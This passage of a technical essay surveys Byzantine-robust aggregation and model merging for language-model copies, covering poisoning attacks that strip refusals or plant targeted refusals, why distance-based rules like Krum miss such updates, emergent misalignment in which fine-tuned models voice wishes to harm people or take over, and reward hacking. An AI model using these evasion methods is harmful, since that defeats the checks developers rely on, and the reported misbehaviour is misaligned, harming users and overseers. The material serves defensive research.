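Suppose three honest copies send +1, three send −1 and a bad copy sends 20, with f = 1. The six updates nearest to any honest one, counting itself, are the six honest updates, so every honest copy gets an average of 0. The bad copy's average is 3.5. The median of the seven averages is 0, which equals the honest mean, while the median of the original updates is 1. If the bad copy sends +1 instead, the median after mixing is 0.33. This is much closer to the honest mean than the median without mixing, which is still 1, but further from it than the plain average,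 which is 0.14.

They proved that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient κ, the largest possible squared error divided by the honest variance, to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

Mixing improves the guarantee a lot when few copies are bad. With 1 bad copy in 100, the proven limit for Krum falls from about 5.9 to 0.56. With 10 bad copies in 100, it rises from 6.6 to 6.7, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit there, although mixing may still help in practice.

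Allouah and colleagues tested it on 17 copies, 4 of them bad, that were learning handwritten digits. The digits were very unevenly divided among the copies. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98 per cent accuracy. They ran five attacks against each rule, and these are the results for whichever attack did the most damage:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
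| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

With Krum alone, the model did no better than guessing among ten digits. Bucketing made the geometric median worse, perhaps because splitting 17 copies into groups of two gives 9 groups, and 4 bad copies can corrupt 4 of them. Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but the model still made at least ten times as many errors as it did without an attack. These figures slightly overstate accuracy, since each is the highest the model reached at any point in training.

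Mixing takes more computation than bucketing because the server has to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum.

### An error that no rule can remove

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Suppose that for a certain weight, 90 of 100 copies do best at a value of 0 and the other ten do best at 1. If x is the weight and a is a copy's preferred value, let the copy's error be ½(x − a)². There are two possibilities:

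- All 100 copies are honest. The best shared value is then the mean, 0.1.
- The ten unusual copies are bad and only pretend to prefer 1. The best shared value is then 0.

The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it ends up with the same value in both. Choosing 0.1 would let ten bad copies move the model in one case, while choosing 0 would ignore ten honest copies in the other. The safest choice is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way. More training does not help, because the server still could not distinguish the two cases.

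Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general proof. For any method, there are cases in which the squared length of the gradient at the final weights is at least

(f/n) · G² / 4.

The squared gradient would be zero at the best weights. In the example, f/n is 0.1 and the honest spread G² in the first case is 0.09, so the formula gives about 0.0023. The actual squared gradient at 0.05 is 0.0025.

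The unavoidable error grows with both the share of bad copies and the differences among honest ones. If honest copies could differ without limit, the ten unusual copies could report a preferred value of 1,000 or a million, and the server would have no grounds for rejecting it. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) describes robustness as unachievable without some limit on this heterogeneity.

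Allouah and colleagues call mixing optimal because its error also grows in proportion to (f/n) · G², but this ignores constant factors. With 10 bad copies in 100, the upper bound they prove on the squared gradient for mixing followed by Krum is about 27 G², while the lower bound is 0.025 G², so the true worst case could be anywhere in between.

Assuming too many bad copies makes the error larger. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that if the server assumes f̂ of n copies are bad and the true number f is no higher than f̂, the squared gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂). With 100 copies, 2 of them bad, this limit is 0.02 G² if the server assumes 2, 0.11 G² if it assumes 10 and 0.44 G² if it assumes 30. A company that is unsure how many copies might drift together would want to assume a high number, but this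 makes the model worse for honest copies with unusual work.

Training can get around the lower bound if a single set of weights does every copy's work well, which may be possible in a large enough network. Every honest gradient is zero at those weights, so the honest copies come to agree as training proceeds and bad ones become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best weights if the honest gradients never differ too much relative to their mean. With 10 per cent bad copies and a very good robust rule (an error constant of 1), the typical difference must stay below about 41 per cent of the mean gradient's length. In their experiments, larger networks came closer to meeting this kind of condition.

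Language models are very large, so one set of weights may be able to fit what every copy learns if the skills are compatible, such as tax law and programming. No single set can fit conflicting behaviour, for instance when one customer rewards blunt answers and another rewards flattery in the same situations.

### Rare inputs and unusual copies

The proof uses an extreme case, but experiments have shown the same confusion between bad and unusual copies. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors that affect only rare but natural inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes. To the server, a copy with such a backdoor looks much like an honest copy with unusual data. These backdoors got past clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum in tests on images and text. Larger networks were easier to corrupt.

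One test examined what happens to honest participants with rare data. Ten of 200 honest participants had pictures of the airline's planes. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum sometimes did, mainly because it rejects only a few updates per round, so it could not reject all of their updates when several of the ten took part at once.

In another test, one of 91 honest participants had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes. An attacker also took part, using mislabelled pictures of planes. Krum rejected both updates because they were too far from the others. This kept the backdoor weak, but the finished model could not recognise the honest participant's planes. Adding noise to the shared model caused a similar problem, reducing accuracy on the rare planes more than on ordinary ones.

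This is a serious problem for a company that merges copies to pool what they learn. Suppose one of 20 copies learns a new and correct skill that requires raising a certain weight from 0 to 1, while the other 19 leave it at 0. The plain average is 0.05, so the skill enters the shared model weakly and could build up over several rounds. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops even one value at each end. Krum picks one of the other 19 copies. If the new skill changes many weights, Multi-Krum will probably drop the copy that learned it.

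Bucketing and mixing do not help here. With groups of two, one of the ten group averages is 0.5 and the rest are 0, so the median is still 0. With f = 1, mixing averages each of the 19 ordinary copies' updates only with those of the other 18, so the median is again 0. Both remedies can help when honest copies fall into sizeable groups, but a lone copy with a new skill looks like the single bad copy the rule is meant to exclude. The median reflects a new skill only if about half the copies learn it in the same round.

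Centered clipping would let through part of the new skill, up to the clipping limit, but it would also let through a harmful change of the same size.

### Methods that use a trusted reference

Some recent methods give the server information beyond the updates themselves. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server trains on a small set of trusted examples, about 3,000 by default, to produce a reference update. The server rescales every other update to the length of the reference and then turns it toward the reference, more strongly the more the two disagree. At the paper's setting, an update that points the opposite way becomes identical to the reference, and one at a right angle becomes an equal mixture of itself and the reference.

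The experiments used 40 copies, with images divided unevenly among them, and ten copies took part in each round. When 30 per cent of the copies were bad and reversed their updates, the new method was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than FLTrust, an earlier method that also uses trusted data, by 13.4 and 9.8 per cent at the two levels of heterogeneity. FLTrust ignores any update that points away from the reference, which can exclude honest copies with very unusual data. When 60 per cent of the copies were bad, methods that use the geometric median deteriorated severely, while the new method still converged.

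A majority of bad copies can no longer outvote the honest ones, because the server checks updates against its own trusted data. But the result depends on what those data cover. When Xiao and colleagues removed three classes of image from the trusted set, accuracy fell. The trusted data are also likely to lack examples of a new skill. If the update for that skill is at a right angle to the reference, the server keeps half of it, which is better than rejecting it, but the server also keeps half of a harmful update at the same angle.

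*Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) compares models by their behavior instead of the distance between their weights, since two models with similar weights can behave quite differently. Each copy receives the other copies' models and uses its own validation data to measure whether their predictions respond to small weight changes in the same way as its own. It merges only with models whose responses are similar enough to its own.

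They tested this on five sets of images with five to eight copies each, and raised the number of bad copies from one to all but one. The other methods had severe problems once more than half the copies were bad, while this one remained stable. However, the faults were crude: added noise, reversed weights or random weights. On the dataset with the greatest differences between copies, honest copies agreed less with each other, so the researchers had to set a lenient threshold to avoid excluding useful ones. The method also gives each copy its own merged model, so it does not produce the single shared model that a company would need to replace every copy.

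## Misaligned updates in language models

The experiments described so far mostly used small networks that classify images or predict the next word, and a corrupted update made them give particular wrong outputs. A corrupted update can change a chatbot's behavior more broadly. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and an update can make a chatbot refuse less often while leaving it as fluent and useful as before. Several teams have tested what happens when some copies of a language model learn to answer harmful requests and the server merges them with the rest.

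### Copies that learn from harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They used ten copies of Llama2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and gave each copy 500 examples. Seven copies trained on real users' conversations with chatbots, and three trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three copies at random, each took ten training steps on a LoRA update, and the server averaged the three updates. The starting model had no safety training, so the shared model could learn to refuse only from the real conversations.

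The team then gave the finished model the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard list, and measured how often it replied safely. They computed one score with a rule-based check for stock refusal phrases and another with MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

In one setting, the honest copies trained on the LMSYS-Chat conversations, and the malicious copies trained on harmful answers written by another language model. Adding three malicious copies lowered the rule-based score from 82.9 to 43.3 per cent and the MD-Judge score from 66.2 to 11.4 per cent. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions was 4.19 with or without them, so a test of general quality would have missed the change.

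The abstract reports that safety fell by up to 70 per cent and that six existing defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, recovered at most 4 points. In the detailed results, however, the largest drop is about 55 percentage points, and a defence called DnC regained 15 points on the rule-based score in one setting. But on MD-Judge no defence regained more than about 5 points with ten copies, and none came close to restoring the original safety.

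Ye and colleagues also tried 50 and 100 copies, with 30 per cent of them malicious as before. The MD-Judge score fell from about 55 per cent to 11 per cent with 50 copies and 9 per cent with 100, so using more copies did not help.

### How the loss grows with the malicious share

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the experiment with two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the ten copies, 500 examples per copy, three participants per round and 100 rounds, but varied the number of malicious copies. With harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and honest data from LMSYS-Chat, plain averaging gave these safety scores:

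| Malicious copies | Llama: rule-based | Llama: MD-Judge | Qwen: rule-based | Qwen: MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90.8 | 75.8 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 of 10 | 60.8 | 20.8 | 77.7 | 66.9 |
| 3 of 10 | 51.7 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 44.2 |
| 4 of 10 | 43.3 | 7.3 | 55.0 | 39.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 45.8 | 7.7 | 39.0 | 24.4 |

Most of the damage to Llama came from the first two malicious copies, which lowered its rule-based score by 30 points. The third lowered it by another 9. Qwen's caution declined more gradually. Neither model became clearly less helpful on ordinary questions.

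Tao and colleagues then compared aggregation rules with three malicious copies out of ten. They used BeaverTails for the harmful answers again, and either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, another collection of real conversations, for the honest data. The rule-based scores were:

| Aggregation | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no malicious copies | 90.8 | 84.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
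| Averaging | 51.7 | 49.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 | 60.4 | 65.8 |

For Llama with LMSYS-Chat, Multi-Krum did about as well against three malicious copies as plain averaging did against two. With WildChat, both robust rules scored below plain averaging, though a gap of two or three points could be chance with 520 requests. Multi-Krum was more useful with Qwen, where it recovered about a third of the lost safety. The trimmed mean made little difference in most settings.

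These tests put the robust rules at a disadvantage because only three copies take part in each round. If three of the ten copies are malicious, a random draw of three includes at least two of them 18 per cent of the time, giving them a majority. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates to tolerate one malicious copy, so it doesn't hold if even one of the three is malicious. The poor results here don't contradict the proofs, and the rules might work better for a company whose copies all take part in every round.

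### Tests with every copy in every round

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) used a setting that is fairer to Multi-Krum, in which all ten copies of Llama2-7B took part in each of 30 rounds. The malicious copies taught the model to refuse harmless questions about a particular topic or group, such as a political party or lawyers. Such a model could deny some people help while working normally for everyone else.

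Two of the ten copies were malicious, which Krum's condition allows. The shared model refused 95 per cent of questions about the US Democratic Party under plain averaging and 92 per cent under Multi-Krum. In a stronger version of the attack, where the malicious copies also changed their training objective, the figures were 98 and 96 per cent. The model still answered most questions on other topics.

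The model's safety score stayed around 90, because a test for harmful answers counts a refusal as safe. A company would have to test for unjustified refusals separately, and it might not think to test the affected topic.

Al Mamun and colleagues report that, in the same setting, existing defences caught older kinds of poisoning, which rely on a fixed trigger phrase. Multi-Krum's failure here therefore doesn't mean it fails against every corrupted update to a language model.

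Later training on other data weakened the refusals but did not remove them. In a separate test without merging, the team took a model that refused about 90 per cent of the targeted questions and trained it on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes over these examples, it still refused 19 to 27 per cent of the targeted questions, depending on the target.

The main gap in this evidence is that most tests corrupt at least 20 per cent of the copies. Al Mamun and colleagues instead varied the malicious share from 1 to 20 per cent and found that refusals rose with it. With one malicious copy in ten, the shared model refused 59 per cent of the targeted questions on average over four targets, and 66 per cent under the stronger attack. But one in ten is still a large share. The earlier test by Biswas and colleagues had only one malicious participant among 16, but its neighbours gave it more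 than equal weight.

No published test seems to have measured harmful answers with less than 5 per cent of the copies corrupted. If Llama's rule-based score fell in proportion to the malicious share between 0 and 20 per cent, it would fall by about 7 or 8 points at 5 per cent. The true drop could be larger, since the measured curve is steepest at the start. It could also be close to zero if the honest copies' examples of refusal outweigh such a small malicious share.

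### Why distance-based rules miss these updates

A copy that trains on harmful requests and answers learns to answer directly and in detail, much as an honest copy does when it trains on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues argue that the two kinds of training therefore move the weights in similar ways, and that rules comparing whole updates cannot easily tell the harmful updates from the honest ones.

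One experiment trained ten copies on five datasets, with two copies per dataset. Two of the datasets were harmful, so four of the copies were malicious. The cosine similarity between every pair of updates at the end of training showed that the malicious copies did not form a group. The aggregation rule Krum wrongly gave two honest copies no weight.

For refusals, Al Mamun and colleagues found that the malicious updates were even closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were. This can help a malicious update under Krum, which favours updates near the centre. Their explanation is that the model already knows how to refuse, so it needs only a small change to refuse more often. They measure the change in the model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model now refuses a question with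 probability p, the smallest change that raises this to α is

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

By this formula, raising the probability of refusal from 1 to 90 per cent is a change of about 3.8. Raising the probability of another kind of answer from one in a million to 90 per cent is a change of about 12.1, and changing the wording within that kind of answer adds more. The formula measures changes in the model's answers, not its weights, but in the team's experiments the weight updates for refusals were also smaller.

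Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, can distinguish malicious LoRA updates from honest ones. The classifier takes the part of an update that belongs to the model's first layer, rescales it to a length of one, multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds up the results. The sum determines the probability that the update is malicious. The most accurate version uses a separate LoRA update that each copy trains only for this purpose. It detected more than 99 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of honest ones.

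Krum, which compares updates by distance, can miss malicious updates that a trained classifier detects. Suppose a model has a million weights, and every update contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each weight. Malicious updates also share a shift of length 10 in one direction. The squared distance between two honest updates averages about 2,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,800. Between an honest update and a malicious one, the average is 2,000,100. The extra 100 is too small compared with the normal variation for Krum to use. But a classifier that has learned the direction of the shift can ignore the noise in all other directions, and along that direction the malicious updates are on average 10 standard deviations away from the honest ones.

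In Ye and colleagues' tests, comparing whole updates with one another, without any labelled examples, did not expose the malicious copies, though their updates may still have differed from the others. Tao and colleagues showed that updates contain enough information to identify a kind of misconduct for which the developer already has labelled examples. Their classifier learned from the same harmful datasets as the malicious copies in the test, but from different examples.

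Timing may also explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues looked at updates from the last of 100 rounds, when honest copies have less in common. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on the first ten rounds, and the versions of it that examined the copies' ordinary updates became less precise as training continued.

A classifier may miss misconduct it has not learned to recognise. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a classifier that detects poisoned LoRA weights, after adding examples of their own attack with other targets to its training data. It still classified all ten of their poisoned sets of weights as harmless, although it caught weights poisoned in other ways. Goal drift would be even harder to detect, because there may be no examples of it to train on in advance.

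### Unsafe updates from honest copies

In all these experiments, someone deliberately chose the bad examples. *FedDetox* (2026) argues that ordinary use can have a similar effect, because honest users also produce material that looks harmful out of context, such as when a developer fixes insecure code or someone discusses a sensitive political subject. If copies train on such data without filtering, the shared model may lose some of its earlier safety training.

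A shared model's safety scores can also be lower when no copy is malicious. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the honest copies' conversations with programming exercises, the shared model's rule-based safety score was 60.0 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for conversations alone, and its MD-Judge score was 42.1 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent. Programming exercises are harmless, but they contain few examples of refusing a dangerous request.

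Al Mamun and colleagues found a larger difference. The shared model scored 38.5 for safety when honest copies trained only on ordinary instructions, and 95 when safety examples made up 3 per cent of each copy's data (about 15 of 500 examples). The starting models in both studies had little or no safety training to lose, so these results mainly show how much caution the models failed to learn. They still suggest that a company should keep some safety examples in every copy's training.

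### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave more broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

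Training data can look fairly harmless and still have this effect. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) mentions earlier cases in which models were trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences or on harmless reward hacks, which earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Cursor's Composer learned reward hacks from live feedback. Cursor did not report any broader misconduct, but a copy could become misaligned this way through its work and then send an honestly computed update to the server.

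Researchers have several partial explanations. The new training may overwrite some of the model's earlier safety training, or it may strengthen an internal pattern that corresponds to a malicious character. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a model's weights change less when it becomes misaligned in general than when it becomes misaligned on one narrow task. If that holds for copies in a fleet, the most dangerous updates could be smaller than less dangerous ones, and rules that reject updates for being large or far from the others would be more likely to accept them.

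It is less clear how common the problem is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used LoRA to train 12 open models on insecure code. They also trained the same models on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of further training. They then gave each model 240 sentences to complete, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and had another language model rate the completions from 0 to 10.

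Only 2 of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned in both runs of training on insecure code. They were the two largest that had already been trained to follow instructions, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. The larger scored 3.1 points lower than its secure-code counterpart in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other. Three more models showed the effect in only one run.

The two 2026 papers differ on whether small models are at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments that reliably produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion. The training data probably account for much of the difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly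 misaligned on the same test, though large models were affected more.

### Stopping before the misconduct appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during its 40 training steps and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned in other ways. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 per cent of the skill after 8 steps but showed no significant broader misalignment. The broader misalignment appeared soon afterwards.

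Seven training runs on insecure code ended in significant misalignment. Stopping early could have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill in five of them, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two. OpenAI's service did not let the team save GPT-4o partway through training, so they lowered its learning rate to 3 per cent of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 per cent of the skill.

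Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned, on average, only 39 per cent of the task, and no model could keep 90 per cent of the skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because bad medical advice is much closer to what their test measures, such as harm and deception. Early stopping may also hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. When the team used prompts designed to provoke misconduct, one of the two consistently affected models behaved about as badly after early stopping as after full training.

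A habit can keep growing over many rounds of merging, even if each copy takes only ten steps per round, because each copy resumes training from new shared weights that already contain part of its earlier update. Frequent merging is therefore no substitute for early stopping, which would require the developer to test for broader misconduct during training and stop using the data that cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model separately, so they did not measure how much emergent misalignment survives a merge.

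A company that controls its copies' training could also try to prevent the problem there. Kaczér and colleagues compared five approaches. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence again:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ · divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It was effective against emergent misalignment, but it also made it harder for the model to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar answers. A copy that has to learn new work could have the same difficulty.

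The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary examples of good answers to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than misaligned models do. The team left out refusals because including them made the trained model's answers less coherent. This method keeps updates from becoming misaligned, so it doesn't depend on the server detecting misaligned ones later.

### Merging a safe model with an unsafe one

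Developers also merge finished language models they trained for different purposes. They often do this once, without further training, which makes it easier to see how the averaging itself affects safety.

One common method uses task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after some training minus its weights before that training, so it is the same kind of object as a local update. If τ is the task vector for safety training, adding τ to a model can make it safer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting τ from a safe model can undo its safety training.

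Merging can improve safety as well as reduce it. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the weight changes from training in a technical field with those from safety training. Models that specialise in such a field are often less safe than general chatbots. The combined models were safer than the specialised ones and remained useful in their field.

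*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the opposite case. It merged instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, the versions from before that training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test for toxic text got worse and then levelled off near the base model's, between about 43 and 60 per cent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merge mainly affected how the models behaved.

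The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because it is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This argument doesn't apply to a company whose unsafe copy exists only inside its own systems, because the merge would put part of that copy's behaviour into every copy that customers use.

A single merge with one unsafe copy among many should have a much weaker effect, but repeated merges can add up. As a rough approximation, suppose one of 20 copies loses all of its safety training in every round, while the other 19 keep theirs unchanged. Each merge then removes 5 per cent of the safety training remaining in the shared weights, so less than half is left after 14 rounds. The model's behaviour may not decline at the same steady rate, and the loss stops sooner if the other copies keep learning from examples of safe conduct.

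## Whether synchronization corrects goal drift or spreads it

Synchronization spreads one copy's drift to all the others, but it also pulls that copy back toward them. Which effect matters more depends mostly on whether copies drift independently or in the same direction.

### A simple model of drift

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements. A single number describes how far a copy's goals have moved from what its developers intended, and every copy starts at zero. In each round, the drift of copy i changes by

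b + εᵢ.

The bias b is the same for all copies and could come from a flawed reward they share. The noise εᵢ comes from copy i's own tasks and customers. It has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent across copies and rounds.

If the copies never merge, each copy's drift after T rounds has mean bT and variance Tσ². If the company averages the copies every round, they all share one drift, with mean bT and variance Tσ²/n. Averaging cancels most of the noise but none of the bias, because if n copies each move by b, their average also moves by b.

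Say the company runs 100 copies for 25 rounds, σ is 1, and a copy becomes harmful when its drift exceeds 2. The standard deviation of the drift is then 5 for separate copies but only 0.5 for synchronized ones. With normally distributed noise, these are the results after the last round:

| Shared bias per round | Mean drift | Share of separate copies above 2 | Chance that all synchronized copies are above 2 |
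|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 0.06 | 1.5 | 46% | 16% |
| 0.08 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 54% | 84% |

Without a shared bias, about a third of the separate copies become harmful, while the synchronized group almost certainly stays safe. With a shared bias of 0.1 per round, a tenth of the noise, about 54 of the 100 separate copies become harmful, while the synchronized copies have an 84 per cent chance of all becoming harmful.

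Synchronized copies either all become harmful or all stay safe. With 100 copies and a bias of 0.06, synchronization cuts the expected number of harmful copies from 46 to 16, but it also creates a 16 per cent chance that all 100 become harmful. Without synchronization, that chance is practically zero.

With a bias of 0.1, 38 per cent of separate copies are above the line after 10 rounds, while the synchronized group has a 0.08 per cent chance of being above it. Both figures are 50 per cent after 20 rounds, and after 40 rounds they are 62 per cent for separate copies and 99.9 per cent for the synchronized group. A company that checked only after 10 rounds would mistakenly conclude that merging had made its copies much safer. With 1,000 copies instead of 100, the chance that the synchronized group has crossed the line after 25 rounds rises from 84 to 99.9 per cent, because less noise remains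 that could keep the group below the line by luck.

The figures for synchronized copies apply just after a merge. Between merges, each copy also has the noise from its latest round. Even with no bias, about 4 per cent of the copies would be above the line just before the 25th merge, and the merge would bring them back below it.

Averaging reduces drift most when a single copy is the outlier. If only one of n copies drifts, by D, every copy has a drift of D/n after the merge. With 100 copies, a drift of 10 becomes 0.1. But if the same copy drifts by 10 in every round, it adds 0.1 to the shared drift each time, just as a shared bias of 0.1 would. An attacker could also scale up its update to offset the division by n.

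### What the drift model assumes

Averaging spreads one copy's drift of 10 over all 100 copies, but the total is still 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with drift. If harm is proportional to drift, total harm stays the same. If harm grows with the square of drift, synchronization never increases total harm, because the average squared drift falls from (bT)² + Tσ² to (bT)² + Tσ²/n. With a bias of 0.1, it falls from 31.25 to 6.5. Synchronization can increase the expected number of harmful copies only if harm begins fairly abruptly, as it does at the line in the example, and the shared bias carries the group past that point.

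The model also leaves out any correction of drift. If later training removed 5 per cent of the accumulated drift per round, as in the earlier rough model of a backdoor, the chance of a joint crossing after 25 rounds with a bias of 0.1 would fall from 84 to about 4 per cent. Over later rounds, the chance would rise toward 50 per cent, because the mean drift would level off at 2. Stronger correction would keep the group safe indefinitely, but weaker correction would only delay the crossing.

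Another assumption is that the bias stays the same however far the copies have drifted. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports evidence against this from work on a tipping process, in which small losses of alignment accumulate until they reach a critical threshold, after which alignment collapses. If drift speeds itself up this way, a synchronized group that passes the threshold would be harder to recover than the model suggests.

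The calculation's most important assumption is that behaviour changes in proportion to the weights, so that a copy with a hundredth of the original weight change has a hundredth of the original drift in its goals. Experiments on merging misaligned models show that real models often don't behave this way.

### Evidence that averaging cancels individual errors

Researchers call the average of several models that started from the same weights and trained separately a model soup. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, analysed soups of language models with a formula much like the one for squared drift. They assume that the runs are independent and that the error rises like a bowl around the best weights. For N runs, the expected error above the minimum is then

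B + V/N.

V is the part from differences between runs, and averaging divides it by N. B is the part from the runs' average position, so adding more runs does not remove an offset they all share.

Their experiments used a language model with 7.9 billion weights. They started several training runs from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on the same kind of data, but varied settings such as the data order or learning rate. Averaging the best checkpoints from a single run gave a score of 68.55 on a set of benchmarks, and averaging checkpoints from three runs gave 68.96. In another test, the best score rose from 68.79 with two runs to 69.08 with five, and each additional run helped less. Pairs of runs that had moved in the most different directions gained the most from merging. Huang and colleagues write that no amount of merging removes shared error.

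These gains are small, and other recent soups show no gain distinguishable from chance. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four training runs of a model that ranks search results, and the improvement was close to the normal difference between runs. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Four-model soups scored 0.3 percentage points higher than their members, with an uncertainty range from −0.6 to 1.3. But the averages did behave like compromises. Two of the original models disagreed on 9.5 per cent of test decisions, while a merged pair differed from each of its members on 5.2 per cent. Averaging that corrects independent drift should look roughly like this, with each copy's peculiarities shrinking while the average quality stays about the same.

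Merging can also make models worse. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, merged all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 versions of an image model. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better of the two models they combined, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. The pairs that improved when merged had updates pointing in similar directions, which seems to contradict the finding by Huang and colleagues that different directions help.

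Two differences between the studies probably explain much of this. Huang and colleagues merged only runs whose training error was within 1 per cent of the standard run's, while the 70 image models came from widely varying settings. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used a merging rule that multiplies the average update by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity between the two updates. When c is 0.2, the rule keeps only a third of the average update, so when a pair's updates differ, the rule itself removes much of what they learned. Plain averaging does not shrink the average update in this way. Copies doing similar work are therefore more like the runs in *Trajectory Soup*, but copies with very different jobs could interfere with one another as some of the image models did.

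Averaging also requires the copies to stay fairly close together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging language models trained from scratch in separate runs gave nearly random performance, but averaging worked well when the runs continued from an already trained model. *ORBIT* (2026) fine-tuned language models for a retrieval task that made them forget much of their general language ability. Only methods that averaged weights repeatedly during training kept both skills at useful levels. Those methods average weights from different points in time rather than from different copies, but the result suggests that merging copies often is safer than merging them once after they have moved far apart.

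Flawed feedback is a likely source of goal drift, and researchers have also tried merging within the models that provide it. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges specialised parts of a reward model, which scores answers during training, so that a chatbot has fewer individual biases to exploit. This reduced reward hacking, but the paper notes that earlier methods using several reward models can remain vulnerable when those models have similar biases.

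### Merging misaligned models

The most direct evidence on misalignment comes from Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They worked with LoRA updates that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Both kinds of training produce emergent misalignment, so the models also gave misaligned answers to general questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged one of these updates either with a harmless update or with the other misaligned one, and measured how much of the broad misalignment survived:

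| Partner's share of the mix | Qwen, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 30% | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |

An equal mix of the misaligned update and a harmless one kept about 1 per cent of the misalignment, whereas it would have kept half if behaviour changed in proportion to the weights. Averaging therefore corrects an isolated misaligned copy much better than the drift model predicts, at least in its visible behaviour.

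The columns for misaligned partners illustrate shared bias. One model's update came from medical advice and the other's from financial advice, but both models were broadly misaligned, and the merge preserved nearly all of that misalignment. The same could happen in a fleet if copies doing quite different work developed the same general fault.

A low score after a merge doesn't mean the weights are back to normal. An equal mix still contains half of the misaligned update, and further updates in the same direction could bring the behaviour back. The refusal backdoor in the test by Biswas and colleagues also built up before it became visible. This makes a sudden change from harmless to harmful drift more realistic than a steady increase.

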